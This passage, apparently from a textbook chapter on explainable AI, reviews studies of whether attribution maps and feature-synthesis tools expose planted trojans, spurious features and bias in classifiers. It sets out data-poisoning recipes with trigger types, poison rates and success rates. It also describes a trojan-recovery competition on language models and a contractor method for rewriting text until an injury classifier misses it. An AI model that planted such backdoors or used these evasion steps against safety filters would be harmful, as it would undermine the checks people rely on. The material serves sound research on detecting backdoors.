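The lines on the explanation card come from running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general for finding out what happens when a feature changes. They analyse how much computation this takes for the spurious-feature task, assuming that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input.

The examiner draws n random values of the feature from a range of width δ, runs the model on each, and reports a dependence if the output ever changes. A feature with no effect never triggers a report, so the specificity is 1. If the output changes by ε at some point, it must also have changed, by less, at all points within ε/L on either side. Each query therefore has a probability of 2ε/(Lδ) of landing where there is a change, and

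sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. Checking ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes far more queries. A random combination must be right in all ten at once, which happens with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about once in 9,500 queries. Bilodeau and his co-authors say a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries; their formula gives about 22,000.

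Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the largest change lies well inside the range. If it lies at the edge, half of the interval around it falls outside the range, and the examiner needs 11 queries instead of five for one feature. For ten features with the largest change in a corner, the probability per query drops to 0.2¹⁰, and the examiner needs about 22 million queries. For any method that has to work on every model of this kind, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, though a method that exploits the structure of a particular model may need far fewer.

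Direct queries can reveal behaviour of the four-pixel classifier that the maps did not show. An examiner could start from the test image (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and try random brightness levels for the fourth pixel. Each try has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 0.9 and raising the score, so after 22 queries the examiner has a 90% chance of having seen the score rise. An examiner who tried only levels that occur in the test set, which go up to 0.5, would never see this rise.

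Varying one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on two features together. In the variant with the hidden term 30 · max(0, x₄ − x₃ − 0.9), changing the fourth pixel alone cannot activate the term in this image, because the third pixel is at 0.5. The examiner would have to change both pixels in the same query.

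## Robustness: failures set off by features absent from the test images

It is easy to try changing two pixels at once in a four-pixel image, but a classifier of photographs may fail when the image contains an object that nobody would think of adding. To test whether explanations can reveal such failures in advance, researchers deliberately train them into models. A behaviour planted this way is called a trojan, or backdoor, and the input feature that sets it off is its trigger. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can check whether a tool has found it.

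### Twelve planted trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. They trained the network for two more passes through the training set after altering a small share of the images or labels, a technique known as data poisoning. The trojans are of three types:

- **Patch:** The researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley-face emoji, into 1 of every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label. They varied the patch's position and colours, and blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to react to sharp edges.
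- **Style:** They redrew a whole photograph in the style of another picture, such as a heap of jellybeans, again in 1 of every 3,000 cases.
- **Natural feature:** They left the photographs alone. A separate detector found pictures that already contained a fork, for example, and the researchers changed the labels of about 1 in 1,500 images.

Four of the patch and style trojans work only on photographs of one class. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the trigger to images of other classes and kept their correct labels.

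The success rates in the table come from the published version of the work, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Each rate is the share of validation photographs with the trigger to which the classifier assigned the planted label.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Planted label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | any image | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | any image | albatross | 93.3% |
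| Green star | Patch | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | any image | vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | any image | ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | ladles | capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | any image | cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | any image | bucket | 38.7% |
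| Sandwich | Natural feature | any image | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | any image | spoonbill | 42.8% |

On ordinary validation photographs, the network's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

### Why maps of ordinary images miss the trigger

Suppose, for simplicity, that the smiley trojan only adds a term to the bullfrog score, and that this term is zero unless an emoji is in view. The emoji then acts like the bright fourth pixel in the toy classifier, and the trojan leaves a photograph's map unchanged unless the method evaluates the classifier on an image containing an emoji. Examiners also usually ask for a map of the class the network chose, and if that class is "wallet", the map explains a score that the trojan doesn't affect.

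A trigger can also escape notice simply because it is rare. If 1 in 3,000 images contains it, the probability that 20 random images contain none is (2999/3000)²⁰, or 99.3%. An examiner would need about 2,080 images for an even chance of including one with the trigger, or about 9,000 for a 95% chance, and would then have to notice the one odd map among thousands.

The natural-feature trojans are easier to find, since some test photographs already contain forks. If forks are as common in the validation set as the relabelled images were in training, about 33 of its 50,000 photographs contain one, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". An examiner who sorted the network's mistakes by label might find these errors without using any map.

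The same problem affects some explanations of a whole model. *Birds look like cars* (2025) examines networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. Users can inspect these networks by viewing typical image parts for each prototype. The researchers planted trojans in networks that classify skin lesions, which worked 89% to 97% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Inspecting the prototypes did not immediately reveal the trojans, because none of the images used to illustrate the prototypes contained a trigger.

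### Side effects of planting a trojan

Real training adjusts weights throughout the network rather than adding a separate term to one score, so it may also change how the network processes ordinary images. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether such side effects are visible. They collected 24 ResNet-50 networks with known abnormalities and 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random training seed.

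They tested the attribution methods Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. They also tested caricatures, synthetic pictures that exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to in a photograph.

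For each photograph, they computed an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the suspect network's picture to the 12 normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones).

The distance is another neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 random test photographs. A method detected an abnormal network if that network's average score was higher than every normal network's.

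Ten of the networks had stark abnormalities, such as training on very noisy images, and most of these abnormalities clearly lowered accuracy. Every method detected at least nine of these ten networks. The other 14 networks had subtler abnormalities, and the methods did much worse on them. The table gives the number of networks detected.

| Method | Trojan (of 6) | Trained with class numbers printed on images (of 4) | Trained without one class (of 3) | Trained on blurred faces (of 1) |
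|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures these methods produce for ordinary images can therefore contain some trace of a trojan, but these results make detection look easier than it is. Half of the trojans came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, whereas patch trojans in the benchmark by Casper et al. used 1 in 3,000 images. Few examiners have a dozen normal networks that differ from the suspect one only in their random seed. Even a successful detection shows only that the network is unusual and doesn't identify the trigger.

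Some of the counts are also unstable. Guided backpropagation detected four trojaned networks, but when Denain and Steinhardt measured the distance with two other networks, it detected one with one of them and five with the other. The single detection by Integrated Gradients could easily be luck, because a normal thirteenth network would have about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring higher than the other 12.

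### When the trigger is in the picture

Denain and Steinhardt also gave the methods 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the abnormal network behaves differently, such as photographs with the trigger. They calculated how often a random image from the second set had a higher anomaly score than a random one from the first, where guessing would give 0.5. On each of the six trojans, all four attribution methods scored between 0.94 and 1, even Integrated Gradients, which had detected only one of the six from ordinary photographs.

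The methods can therefore detect a trojan's effect in an image that contains the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt point out that an examiner in practice has the harder task of anticipating which inputs will make the model fail.

A high anomaly score means only that a map looks different from those of normal networks; the map may not highlight the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested whether attribution tools highlight triggers, using ten tools that rely on gradients and six that alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. They pasted patch triggers into 100 photographs and compared each tool's map with the trigger's true location.

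The measure changed between versions of the work. The first version used the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the map and a mask with 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere. It compared the tools with a blank map and with an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the classifier. Most tools usually beat the edge detector but almost always lost to the blank map. Only Occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes, frequently beat both.

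A map can be informative without beating a blank one, as the researchers warned. The trigger covers about 8% of the picture, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map with 1 at every trigger pixel and 0.1 everywhere else has an error of 0.092, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. The researchers added that the blank map is still a weak baseline, since a map marking a single trigger pixel and nothing else would beat it.

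The published version uses the correlation between map and mask instead. The map with the faint background would have a correlation of 1, while a blank map has no defined correlation, so only the edge detector remains as a baseline. The published version also adds a second network, VGG-19. Occlusion was again the only tool that consistently beat the baseline. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, beat it on average, but by modest margins.

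The correlation may still understate what some tools show, because the maps could contain negative values, which lower the correlation when they fall on the trigger. A later benchmark, *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), found that gradient methods located triggers better when they ignored the sign.

Yang and his co-authors tested nine methods on three image collections. They replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest with those from the same photograph without the trigger, then checked whether the network still gave the planted label. Methods that use gradients directly or integrate them generally did better than Grad-CAM and a similar method that produces coarse maps. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to locate. The researchers left out Occlusion, LIME and SHAP because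 they considered such methods unreliable and slow.

### Finding triggers without examples of them

Casper and his co-authors also tested nine feature-synthesis tools, two of which they had developed themselves. These tools construct inputs, or features to insert into inputs, that cause a chosen output. The researchers gave the tools no images containing the triggers, but they did supply the target label and, for trojans that work on only one class, that class as well. An examiner who had no particular label in mind would have to search all 1,000.

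Each tool produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw those from all nine. Participants chose which of eight possible triggers the pictures resembled. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning, and random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

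No single tool enabled participants to identify the triggers more than half of the time. The group that saw the results of all the tools did best, although its lead was not statistically significant. As *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* notes, even this group was right less than half of the time (49%). If its members guessed at random whenever they did not recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42% of the triggers.

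No tool succeeded on the style trojans. Some correct answers may have been accidental. The pictures from one tool, TABOR, looked essentially like noise, but the researchers suspect that the noise sometimes resembled the right option more than the wrong ones.

SNAFUE, one of the two new tools, searches a collection of real image patches for ones that make the classifier output the chosen label. In a separate run, the collection also included the four actual patch triggers. The correct trigger was among SNAFUE's ten best patches in only two of the four cases.

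Casper and colleagues scored attribution maps by correlation and synthetic pictures by people's answers, which weakens their conclusion that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools. They did not ask participants to identify a trigger from an attribution map, and someone shown a wallet with a green star on it, labelled "orangutan", might well suspect the star. The benchmark does show that an examiner can sometimes identify a trigger without any image that contains it, which attribution maps of ordinary images did not make possible.

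### The 2024 competition and later contests

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* then offered $4,000 for the best method that beat the 49% record. It offered another $1,000 for each of four natural-feature trojans that the researchers had planted in the same network without revealing the triggers. The competition ended in March 2024.

In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with a modified version of one of the original tools. The secret trojans were weaker than the published ones, and each entry had one guess per trojan.

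| Secret trigger | Planted label | Success rate | Correct guesses (of 5 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

Yun's team and Angus Nicolson identified all four. Some of the wrong guesses suggest why the task is difficult. One entry guessed a barrel for the drum and boxing gloves for the punching bag. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag, so the search had apparently found features the network would associate with the label even without a trojan.

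Both winning methods dealt with this problem by comparing the trojaned network with an ordinary one. Nicolson ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was. This is a sensible way to find a planted trojan if an ordinary network is available, but it would not find a fault that both networks share.

The organisers combine the original results with those of the competition and conclude that various methods can help people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, but style trojans remain hard to find.

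Most other trojan competitions have set tasks other than recovering the trigger. The largest listed in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) was a series of 27 tasks, run by the US standards agency NIST between 2020 and 2024, that asked participants to detect trojans or reduce their effect. Participants can detect a trojan without identifying its trigger. The 2025 contest that the paper describes did ask for the triggers, in models that forecast several time series at once.

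### Maps compared with the examples themselves

Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that an examiner who already has a dataset may learn as much, or more, from looking at how the network handles its images as from using an attribution tool. For example, an examiner can notice the green star by comparing photographs of wallets that the network calls orangutans, and attribution maps don't help if there are no such photographs. On this view, attribution is useful only in the narrow range of cases where the examiner has the relevant images but cannot see what they have in common.

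Their evidence is a user study in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). In it, 320 people without special training judged whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label. Others saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier, or the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph. The table gives the share of correct judgements on a mix of correctly labelled, mislabelled and adversarial images.

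| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. Nguyen and his co-authors found the same preference for examples in a smaller study with 11 experts. On dog breeds, however, people did significantly worse with either the similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence alone. Most people know little about dog breeds, so the extra material may have misled them.

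The study supports the claim only in part. Before each question, every participant saw three random training images of the predicted class, so the study compared adding a map with adding more examples. The maps helped on natural ImageNet photographs, where accuracy rose from 84.8% with the confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a heatmap. But the map of the eye-catching object also did well there, so some of the benefit may have come from directing people's attention rather than from explaining the classifier. Participants judged one image at a time and did not have to predict what the network would do with others.

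The husky experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues is evidence against the stronger claim, because about twice as many students mentioned snow after seeing the explanations as after seeing only the predictions. The experiment had no control group that took a second look without explanations, but the increase is large. Maps can evidently draw people's attention to something in front of them that they had overlooked.

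### Using attributions to search for failures

Attributions can also help an examiner move beyond the known examples by editing one and computing attributions for the edited version. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used them this way in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a language model to reject any story continuation in which someone gets hurt, and paid contractors to find injuries that it missed.

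The contractors rewrote a passage that described an injury until the classifier accepted it, while keeping the injury in the text. Their software highlighted the words, or parts of words, for which the gradient of the classifier's output was largest. Clicking on one opened a list of plausible replacements, ordered by how much each lowered the injury score. The software reran the classifier after every edit.

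With these aids, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure of the original classifier, compared with 20 minutes without them. Ziegler and his co-authors then trained the classifier on failures found by several methods. After that, finding a new failure took 26 minutes with the aids and 44 without them.

Ordinary test data could hardly have revealed these failures. In a test on about 100,000 typical passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and retrained classifiers each missed two injuries. A random test of this size could not distinguish between them, even though it took about twice as long to find an input that made the retrained classifier fail.

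This is the best example in favour of using attribution to find unknown failures, but it is unclear how much the attributions contributed. Ziegler and his co-authors did not test the highlighting separately from the list of replacements, which came from querying the classifier directly on altered texts rather than from attribution. People also did much of the work, since they had to change the words while keeping the injury in the story.

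The search is also local. It works when small steps from a known example lead towards a failure and the score improves along the way. For the four-pixel classifier, a search from (0, 1, 0, 0.5) would fail at the first step because the gradient there is zero for the fourth pixel, and an examiner following the highlighting would turn to the first two pixels.

### Whether planted trojans resemble natural faults

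The trojan experiments all use failures that researchers created. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label, so natural faults may be much harder to find. They also caution that a tool's failure on their benchmark is not necessarily strong evidence against it, since 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

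The natural-feature trojans are probably the most realistic. They work less than half the time, and the network learns them from unaltered photographs, much as any ImageNet network learns to associate forks with food. SNAFUE also found comparable faults in a network without planted trojans. For example, pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network label the envelope a carton.

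Language models provide further evidence that trigger-like faults arise without anyone planting them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a competition in which participants had to recover the planted text that made a model produce a given output. Finding some text that produced the output was much easier than finding the planted text, and the unintended triggers were hard to tell from the intended ones. An unintended trigger would count as a miss in the competition's score for recovering the planted text, but it is still a discovery for someone who wants to know what can go wrong.

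Other faults have no trigger. Three of Denain and Steinhardt's networks were each trained without images of one class, such as backpacks, and therefore mislabelled every image of it. None of the five methods detected these networks from ordinary photographs. Even when the researchers supplied images of the missing class, the attribution methods mostly did little better than guessing. Only Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM did clearly better, and only for one of the three classes, a breed of spaniel.

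A patch is an easy case for an attribution map because it occupies a specific part of the image. Casper and his co-authors used only patch trojans to test the attribution tools. A style trigger changes the whole image, as fog or a different camera would, so a map has no particular region to highlight even when the trigger is present.

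## Bias: reliance on features the examiner does not suspect

A classifier can depend on the wrong feature without anyone planting a trigger. The network that told doctors from nurses by their hairstyles learned to do so because hairstyle predicted the job in its training pictures. People call such a classifier biased, which can mean that it relies on a feature it should ignore, either a spurious one such as a watermark or a protected one such as gender. "Biased" can also mean that a classifier makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others.

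### Reliance and error rates

A small example shows how far apart the two complaints can be. A lender rescales incomes to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and has equally many applicants at each level in two groups, A and B. Its classifier approves a loan if the score

f = income − 0.6

is above 0. The score ignores the group, so the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for group membership for every applicant. Two applicants with the same income also get the same SHAP values, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the applicants would behave as follows.

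| Income | Decision | Would repay, group A | Would repay, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | refuse | no | no |
| 0.5 | refuse | no | yes |
| 0.8 | approve | yes | yes |

The classifier makes no mistakes in group A, but in group B it misclassifies a third of the applicants and refuses half of those who would repay. If the two groups swapped their repayment behaviour, the error rates would swap too, but every map would stay the same because attribution methods do not use the true outcomes.

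Suppose the lender now adds 0.2 to the score of everyone in group B. The middle earners in that group get their loans, and the classifier makes no mistakes in either group. Its maps now show that it relies on group membership, which may be unlawful or objectionable for other reasons. Maps can therefore show reliance on a protected feature when the groups' error rates are equal, and no reliance when the rates are very unequal.

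Measuring error rates for each group requires decisions and outcomes for many of its members. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat similar performance across groups as part of the justification for using a model at all. They say that the model's developers and the authorities that use it should show that it is reliable, since the people subject to its decisions cannot be expected to do the statistics.

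Accuracy on a whole test set can hide large differences between groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognise smiling faces in photographs with a watermark. The watermark was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. The network correctly classified 94% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance. On a test set with equally many images of each combination of smile and watermark, its accuracy was 51.3% overall and 7.3% on the worst combination.

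Here reliance on the watermark caused the unequal error rates. But an examiner would have found them only by sorting the images by watermark, which nobody does without already suspecting the watermark. For features that nobody suspects, the practical question is whether an explanation can lead an examiner to suspect them.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that attribution scores are not guaranteed to reveal a spurious feature, but it doesn't establish how often they do so in practice. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this using networks for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and distinguishing ten breeds of dog.

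The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children before puberty. The tag has no medical connection with age, but a network can use it to get the label right.

To check that a network had learned the signal, they defined a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the class in question, then added the signal. The score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to that class. If pasting the tag onto 160 such X-rays changes the label of 144 to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

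Anyone who suspects the tag can compute this score without an explanation method by pasting the tag onto images and rerunning the network. The researchers then asked what attribution maps add, using three measures that each compare two maps.

| Measure | Map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | faulty network, image with the signal | an ideal map that marks only the signal |
| Cause for concern | faulty network, image without the signal | sound network, image without the signal |
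| False alarm | faulty network, image with the signal | sound network, image with the signal |

They compared maps with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the averages for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
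|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When the image contains the tag, the faulty network's maps mostly highlight it. They are much worse at revealing reliance on the blur. A map can highlight the background, but it cannot show that the network is responding to the lack of sharpness there.

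A highlighted tag does not prove that the network relies on it, either. The researchers also compared the sound networks' maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a faulty network. Similarity ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for the hand X-rays, although adding the tag rarely changed these networks' labels. Guided backpropagation scored highest both here and on the known-signal measure, so part of its success may come from highlighting conspicuous objects whether or not the network uses them.

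### What the cause-for-concern measure can tell us

The cause-for-concern measure is the one that applies to unknown features, because it uses only images without the signal. A high value means that the faulty network's maps look like a sound network's, so they are unlikely to alert an examiner to the fault. Guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for the tag across the three tasks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had already found that maps from methods of this type do not depend on the weights in a network's higher layers, which would explain why two different networks get similar maps.

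The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The maps of the faulty and sound networks therefore differed considerably. The 2022 paper nevertheless concludes that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone don't establish that, but there are good reasons to believe it.

An examiner normally has only one network, with no comparable normal network to check it against. Even with one, a similarity of 0.37 is hard to interpret, because two normal networks trained from different random starting points also produce different maps. Denain and Steinhardt allowed for this by dividing by the typical distance between normal networks, but the cause-for-concern measure includes no such adjustment. And even if the examiner noticed something odd about the map of an untagged hand, nothing in the map would indicate that a tag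 was the feature to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the examiner defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied images of them, but its scores for the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect did not reveal that the networks were faulty. They also tried segmenting images automatically so that nobody had to name the concept. This isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

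### Whether people notice

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned the 200 participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

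| Shown | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told what to look for, though the median ratings are slightly more favourable. With predictions alone, these people rated the faulty classifier as highly as the sound one, but with SmoothGrad or TCAV they rated it a point lower. The training images lowered both ratings, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the classifiers apart. Still, a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a classifier with that rating could easily go into use. Only people who knew about possible signals and saw TCAV scores gave the faulty classifier a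 2.

The 2020 study is more favourable to attribution. It pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The study then compared maps from 15 methods with a background mask weighted by the network's attributions for the background alone. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

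However, the scores depend heavily on the choice of mask. Against a plain mask that marks the whole background equally, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1. One of those two, VarGrad, had the highest score against the weighted mask. More importantly, every image in this test contained the misleading background, and the researchers knew where it was, so the test corresponds to the known-signal measure of 2022 and has no counterpart to the cause-for-concern measure.

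Even users who knew where to look did not always reject a classifier that relied on backgrounds. In a study with 54 people, its median rating was 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. A sound classifier received 4, 4 and 3. Most participants said the maps for the background-reliant classifier did not highlight what they expected, yet some would still have recommended it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

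### Sorting thousands of maps

The best evidence for attribution comes from a feature that nobody had planted or suspected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. The researchers made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model layer by layer until each pixel has a share of it.

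Both classifiers recognised horses well. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The maps for the other classifier, an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older model's response. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's label changed from "car" to "horse".

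In this case, maps of known examples suggested that the tag mattered. This led to a prediction about the altered Ferrari, an input outside the collection, and running the model on it confirmed the prediction.

Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a map for every image of a class and groups similar maps. A person then works out what the maps in each group have in common. For the horse images, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on portrait photographs, and tags on landscape photographs.

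SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by eye. To make photographs square, their software had added padding at the edges. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

SpRAy compares maps by position, which is why it split the tags into two groups. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) groups attributions by meaning instead. A second model finds named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "hooves". The researchers list the average attribution per pixel for each part in Segment Attribution Tables, then average the values or ranks over many images.

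One test of the tables used networks that distinguish horses from zebras, with watermarks added to random corners of some zebra photographs. Once 15% of the zebras in the training set had a watermark, the tables clearly showed its influence. Accuracy on test images with and without watermarks stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. Attribution can thus reveal reliance on a feature before that reliance changes many labels, because a feature can shift a score without moving it past the decision boundary.

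But "watermark" was on the list of 12 parts only because the researchers had replaced "neck" with it. The other parts were all characteristic of a zebra, and an examiner who listed only such parts would have had no row for the watermark. Every test image used for the tables also contained a watermark.

### When the feature is harder to see

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of their tasks had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and a misleading feature that matched the label in 98% of cases for at least one class. They wanted SpRAy to group the images by this feature, so that other methods could use the groups to correct the network.

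SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of squares, where the feature was the brightness of the background. On the faces with watermarks, it placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and 24 did not belong there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading feature was gender, the researchers got no usable groups at all. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they mostly drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the feature could have done the same.

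In the blond-hair task, SpRAy often grouped faces by the colour of the background. The researchers counted this as a failure, but they suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their sample. If so, SpRAy may have found a real fault that they were not looking for.

The study's results on correcting faulty networks are more encouraging. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine datasets, averaged over the four combinations of class and misleading feature. All methods that require group labels received the correct ones.

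| Task | Misleading feature | Uncorrected | Best method without explanations | Best explanation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Tumour slides | colour cast | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Ovarian follicles | size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

An explanation-based method was best on eight of the nine datasets. This is only indirect evidence for attribution maps, because the most successful method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not use them. It alters images until the network's predicted label changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced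 data, standing in for a human expert.

In every successful discovery, the feature was present in the images and someone recognised it. The source tag appears on a fifth of the horse photographs, so ten random maps have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged image. A sample of ten would almost certainly miss a feature as rare as the planted emoji. Whether someone recognises a feature depends on what kind it is. A map that highlights a face, for example, could mean that the classifier uses the smile, the skin colour or the person's gender.

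### What a refused applicant can conclude

A person refused a loan usually has one explanation of one decision, and it comes from the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with debugging, where everyone involved wants to find the fault. A lender who expects a challenge has little reason to provide an explanation that would support it. The lender can choose among many explanations of the same decision, and can make an explanation look harmless.

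Even an honest explanation is weak evidence that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways the refusal could be wrong. The applicant might have repaid the loan, or the true probability of repayment for people with her recorded features might be above the lender's threshold while the model's estimate is below it. An explanation describes the model's estimates and contains neither the outcome nor the true probability, so the applicant has to add her own expectation about one of them.

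Suppose that, according to a counterfactual explanation, a rejected applicant would have received the loan if she earned €10 more a month. She may reasonably expect an otherwise identical applicant who earns €10 more to get the same decision as her. If she is right, the lender has misjudged one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant.

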